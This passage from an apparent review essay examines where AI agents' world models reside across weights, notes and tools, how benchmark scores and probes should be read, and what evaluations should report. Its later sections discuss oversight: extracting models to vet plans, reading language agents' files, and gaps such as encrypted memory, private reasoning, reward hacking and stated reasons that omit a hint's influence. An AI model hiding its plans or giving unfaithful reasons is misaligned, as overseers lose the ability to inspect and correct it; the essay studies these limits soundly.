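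A probe also detects only the variable it is trained to predict, so a linear probe may fail because researchers chose the wrong variable. Linear probes recovered Othello-GPT's board poorly when trained to label pieces as black or white, but accurately when trained to label them as the current player's or the opponent's. Recovering a world model from behaviour doesn't depend on how the network encodes it, but this method can't distinguish a fact in the weights from a fact in the prompt.

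## What the evidence permits one to say about the network

People draw conclusions about a network from an agent's success, a failed test, a drop in score or an accurate probe. The table lists five common inferences, none of which is valid as it stands.

| Inference | What else has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| "The agent succeeds, so the network has a world model." | The agent succeeds at many goals with several steps in the same environment, and nothing outside the weights contains information about that environment. |
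| "The network fails alone, so the agent has no world model." | The network fails however researchers ask, and the notes and tools don't contain a model either. |
| "The score fell without the notes, so the model was in the notes." | The notes described what actions do, the network couldn't supply those facts itself, and only the tasks that needed them suffered. |
| "The network matters most to the score, so it holds most of the model." | Nothing would make this valid, because a share of the variation in scores doesn't measure knowledge. |
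| "A probe finds the state, so the agent plans with it." | Editing the state changes the agent's choice to match, and the agent predicts the results of different actions before it chooses. |

### Success and failure

Suppose a network has no files or tools, and its prompt gives only the goal and the names of the states and actions. If it bets correctly on the machine for every k before it has seen the machine run, the information it used to bet must be in its weights. The theorem then applies to the network itself. Most deployed agents read files or search for information first, so they don't meet these conditions.

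A single success is even weaker evidence, since a program that only replays recorded moves scores 100% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. When an agent without stored notes repairs an unfamiliar program, the most plausible explanation is that its network has learned how programs behave, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues apply a distinction from linguistics between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (what someone does on a particular occasion). A child may fail a test because she misunderstands the question. Similarly, a network that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

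A network may have learned a fact but be able to recall it in only one direction. Networks can often name a celebrity's parent but fail to name the celebrity when given the parent. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that this problem affects facts stored in the weights, and that networks easily reverse such facts when they appear in the context. A researcher who asked only the harder question would wrongly conclude that the network had never learned the fact.

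A network that has no information about a machine can still be part of an agent with a good model of it, as in the earlier example of the notes system. Van Duijn and colleagues warn against anthropomorphism, or attributing human abilities to a system too easily. They also warn against the opposite error, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial and which includes dismissing an ability because the system achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

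### Changes in the score

The island experiment comes closest to showing that part of a world model was in the notes. Erasing one fact from the notes lowered only the score that depended on that fact. But the network still had to interpret the note and act on it.

Without such controls, a change in score can have many causes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a company that cut its agent's tools from 15 to 2 and saw its success rate rise from 80% to 100%. Removing tools doesn't add knowledge, so the improvement must have had another cause. The researchers also read the logs of their own runs to find out why agents did better with their second scaffold than with their plainest one. With the plainest scaffold, agents often found a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or lost track of what they had learned. The second scaffold reduced formatting errors and repeated exploration, and the researchers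 conclude that it didn't make the network more knowledgeable.

Even the modest claim that one network is better than another needs evidence from several scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues calculate how reliably a benchmark ranks networks. Suppose N is the variance between networks that persists across scaffolds and tasks, P is the variance from the pairing of networks with scaffolds, Q is the variance from networks doing better on some tasks than others, and E is the remaining variance. With s scaffolds and t tasks,

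reliability = N / (N + P/s + Q/t + E/(st)).

Adding tasks shrinks the last two terms but leaves P/s unchanged. If P equals N, the reliability can't exceed 0.5 with one scaffold, however many tasks there are. With four scaffolds the limit is 0.8.

On the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, rankings of complete systems have a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994, while rankings of networks have a reliability between 0.148 and 0.841. The lowest network figure is for Online-Mind2Web, where even unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. Scores that are very good evidence about systems can therefore be poor evidence about the networks in them.

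### From a probe to a plan

Van Duijn and colleagues give three possible explanations for why a network seems to have an ability that its actions don't reflect. The network may lack the ability after all, it may use the ability only when prompted, or its internal representation may have no connection to its choice of action. An accurate probe can't show which explanation is right. This applies to the probe in the maze experiment, which often picked a better move than the agent did.

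The same textbook describes better evidence of planning, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the network wrote a rhyming couplet, its activity at the end of the first line already represented candidate rhymes for the second. When researchers suppressed the planned word or injected another, the second line changed. The network had therefore represented a goal in advance and used it. But the goal concerned only its own text, and an agent that plans in an environment also has to predict how the environment will respond.

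Richens and colleagues argue that part of this method risks circular reasoning. It treats an agent's consistent change in behaviour after an edit as proof of a world model, but in their view, expecting that consistency already assumes that the agent has a causal world model. The objection seems weaker when researchers observe the consistent change instead of assuming it. Othello-GPT, for instance, could have predicted nonsense after the edit, but it predicted moves that were legal on the edited board.

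### Three readings of the evidence

People who accept all these qualifications can still disagree about the overall picture.

On one reading, the world model belongs to the whole system. Upreti and colleagues count a record, wherever it is stored, as part of an agent's world model if the agent can use it to choose, verify or revise later actions. They find such information spread across the prompts, weights, databases, tools and scaffold code of current agents. The best support for this reading comes from unfamiliar environments. Networks needed the notes to solve the tasks whose rules were invented, and GPT-6 Astra did much better at new games when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning.

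However, this reading can overrate a system. Most of the agents did worse with a perfect simulator than without one, so an exact world model was of little use to them.

On another reading, the important part of the world model is in the weights, because the network writes the notes, determines when to open them and turns them into actions. The same skill files helped some networks much more than others, and the programs that agents wrote for new games relied on the network's general priors to predict the results of untried moves. If the environment is familiar, the weights can hold nearly all of its rules, as they did in the small network trained on a household simulator.

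But a component can be necessary for using a world model without containing it. The dependence is also mutual, since even an excellent network can't set the right price for a machine it has no facts about.

On the remaining reading, there is no single answer to where the world model is, because the weights and the notes can overlap or depend on each other, and because people can draw the agent's boundary in different places. Upreti and colleagues support a milder version of this view with a list of seven kinds of knowledge that agents need. They find that current agents have general facts in their weights, learn what tools do from written descriptions, and learn how the environment responds from what the tools return. A single percentage would hide these differences.

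This last reading seems right about the model as a whole, but researchers can often locate a particular fact, such as a city's latitude in the weights or an invented rule in a note, even when they can't divide up the model.

The kinds of evidence also sometimes conflict. After training on unrelated observations, one network predicted less accurately but completed more tasks. The first result suggests that its world model got worse, but the second might suggest that it improved. Similarly, in one swap experiment, the scaffold accounted for only a tiny share of the variation in coding results, although no agent could have done the work without the files it read.

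A prediction test without notes is better evidence of what the weights contain than success at a task. The agent's behaviour with its usual notes and tools is better evidence of what it will do than either a prediction test or a probe. The experiments support claims such as "this network predicts household environments well" or "this network can learn the rules of a new game if it keeps a record of its play". An agent's success at running a particular business doesn't establish that the network it is built on has a model of that business.

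### Extracting a model to check an agent's plans

The location of the world model matters for a safety proposal that Richens and colleagues base on their theorem. Several approaches to AI safety need a model that predicts where an agent's plan would lead, so that people or software can reject a dangerous plan before the agent carries it out. But agents may become capable in environments that nobody knows how to model, so Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the agent itself. They point out that this works best for agents that are good at long goals, and that problems such as reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the measure of its success, also become important in these agents.

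For a scaffolded agent, the extracted model describes one configuration of network, scaffold, notes and tools. Suppose an observer extracts from the notes system a probability of 0.7 that the machine starts, and a plan works only if the machine starts at least 12 times in 20 tries. The extracted model gives the plan an 89% chance of success. Later the machine wears out and starts only half the time, and the agent corrects its notes. The agent would now estimate the chance at 25%, but the old extracted model still gives 89%.

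The extracted model can also stop describing the agent while remaining true of the machine. For example, if someone changes the note to 50% by mistake, the model still predicts the machine correctly but no longer predicts the agent's bets. A new network or a change in a tool could have the same effect.

The observer would therefore have to repeat the extraction after every change that might matter. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 21 values of k for each, the procedure takes up to 42,000 queries, all run from the same saved copy of the agent. A real business has far more states, and an agent that updates its notes after every task could make the result obsolete before the observer finished. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal needs algorithms that work at larger scales.

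Two other limits apply even if the agent never changes. First, the extracted model can miss rare events, such as the one-in-a-hundred jam in the earlier example. A plan with 20 presses has an 18% chance of causing at least one jam, but checking the plan against a model that misses the jam would show no risk.

The other limit is that the extracted model may omit causal relationships. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in an environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. For example, if a machine's warning light always comes on at the moment its motor stops, the extracted model might predict both events perfectly but not what would happen if a technician disconnected the light. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt shows that an agent needs a causal model to adapt to a wide enough range of changes in its environment.

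### Beliefs in plain language

An inspector may be able to read a scaffolded agent's notes instead of extracting information from its network. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, argue that this makes such agents much safer than agents that consist only of a trained network. The agents they describe store their observations, beliefs, goals and plans in files as ordinary sentences, and the scaffold determines how the network uses each of them.

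Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Its inhabitants record what they see, use the network to pick out important memories and draw general conclusions, and write a plan for each day. One inhabitant, Sam Moore, decided to run in a local election and spent the day persuading people to vote for him. An inspector could have learned this by reading his files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that people, or less capable AI systems, could detect dangerous plans in the same way.

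By one estimate, if anyone builds AI with general human-level abilities, there is about a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of it. Under two illustrative sets of assumptions, language agents reduce this to 1.9% or 0.05%. These figures also depend on a separate argument that people can state goals to such agents in plain language, so readable beliefs account for only part of the reduction.

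Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that the network remains hard to interpret. They compare it to the human brain, since we explain what people do by their beliefs and desires without understanding their neurons. But people hold many beliefs they have never written down. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asks how much of anyone's beliefs text can capture, and worries that language agents will plan badly because they have only the written beliefs, while people can also draw on what is stored in their brains.

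The experiments suggest that this worry is mistaken. Networks do use knowledge that isn't in the notes. One network followed style rules that were missing from its instructions, and another assumed that a refuelling station would work twice, although this wasn't in its record. Such knowledge helps agents plan, but it weakens the case for safety because an inspector who reads only the files won't find it. The inspector also can't assume that the agent acts on what the files contain, since some agents acknowledge a written skill and then ignore it.

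Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider a network that secretly develops goals of its own. They reply that the network has no reason to mislead anyone, because nobody tells it that its outputs control an agent. In many agents, the network is now told this. Codex's instructions describe the available tools and the folders the agent may write to, and Anthropic's memory tool comes with a warning that the context may be reset.

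Their other reply is stronger. The weights don't change while the agent works, so a network can pursue a long-term plan only if it stores information about the plan in the agent's memory, where an inspector could see it. But the inspector can see it only if the memory is readable. Codex encrypts part of its compacted history, and the setup that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores carried forward private reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't read. Such agents fall partly outside Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's definition, which requires beliefs and goals to be in natural language.

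A network's written reasons may not be its real ones. A 2023 study found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 could be swayed by a hint in the prompt and then give reasons that never mentioned it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that an agent's prompts wouldn't contain such hints, and that GPT-4 didn't make these errors when they tried similar prompts. The first answer seems too optimistic for agents that read web pages and other people's notes.

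Readable notes are still useful for safety because an inspector can change a written belief and see whether the agent's choices change with it. If they do, the note is probably a real guide to the agent's behaviour.

Upreti and colleagues would go further and move as much of the world model as possible out of the weights into explicit structures such as databases and formal rules. The network would propose actions, and a program would check them against the explicit model before the agent acted. Because the agent keeps this model up to date, the check is less likely to rely on old information than one based on an extracted model. But if the agent has written a false rule into the model, plans that depend on it will pass the check. Upreti and colleagues predict that agents with explicit models will do better on their proposed tests, but leave the experiments to later work. Rodionov's results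 give some reason for caution, since merely requiring a program lowered the score in three of four settings.

### What an evaluation has to report

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose that every agent benchmark result come with a "harness card", which describes the scaffold under seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, logging, verification and permissions. The card covers persistent memory but doesn't explicitly require the contents of the memory files. Readers also need those contents to judge what a result shows about the network.

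| Component | What to report | What readers can then judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Exact version, reasoning effort, and when its training data end | Whether it could have learned about the environment in training |
| Scaffold | Version, standing instructions, and what it keeps, summarizes or discards | Whether the network could see its own earlier work |
| External memory | A copy of the files before and after the test, who wrote them, and whether they carried over between tasks | Which facts were available outside the weights |
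| Tools | A full list, including web access, simulators and any tools on the provider's servers | Whether the agent could look up or try out an answer instead of predicting it |

Hardy and colleagues add that an evaluation should specify whether it is meant to rank networks or complete systems. For ranking networks, they recommend testing each one in several scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues require at least two networks in two scaffolds, with the tasks, time limits and scoring held constant.

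To test claims about world models, evaluators should also vary the facts the scaffolds supply. They could run each network with correct notes, no notes, and irrelevant notes of the same length. Upreti and colleagues suggest further tests, such as adding a fact that contradicts later information, or increasing the delay between the agent receiving a fact and needing it. These tests show whether an agent keeps its model consistent and up to date, which a single success rate doesn't measure.

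The extra runs needn't make evaluation more expensive. Hardy and colleagues estimate that the full set of nine benchmarks costs more than $47,000 to run, and that dividing the tasks more evenly among the benchmarks would be about as reliable and cost $19,000. An evaluator could spend the difference on more scaffolds.

Outsiders can't always get the information in the table, because companies keep training data private and may run tools on their own servers. In that case the result can still be good evidence about the system a customer would use, but it can't show how much of the system's knowledge is in the network.
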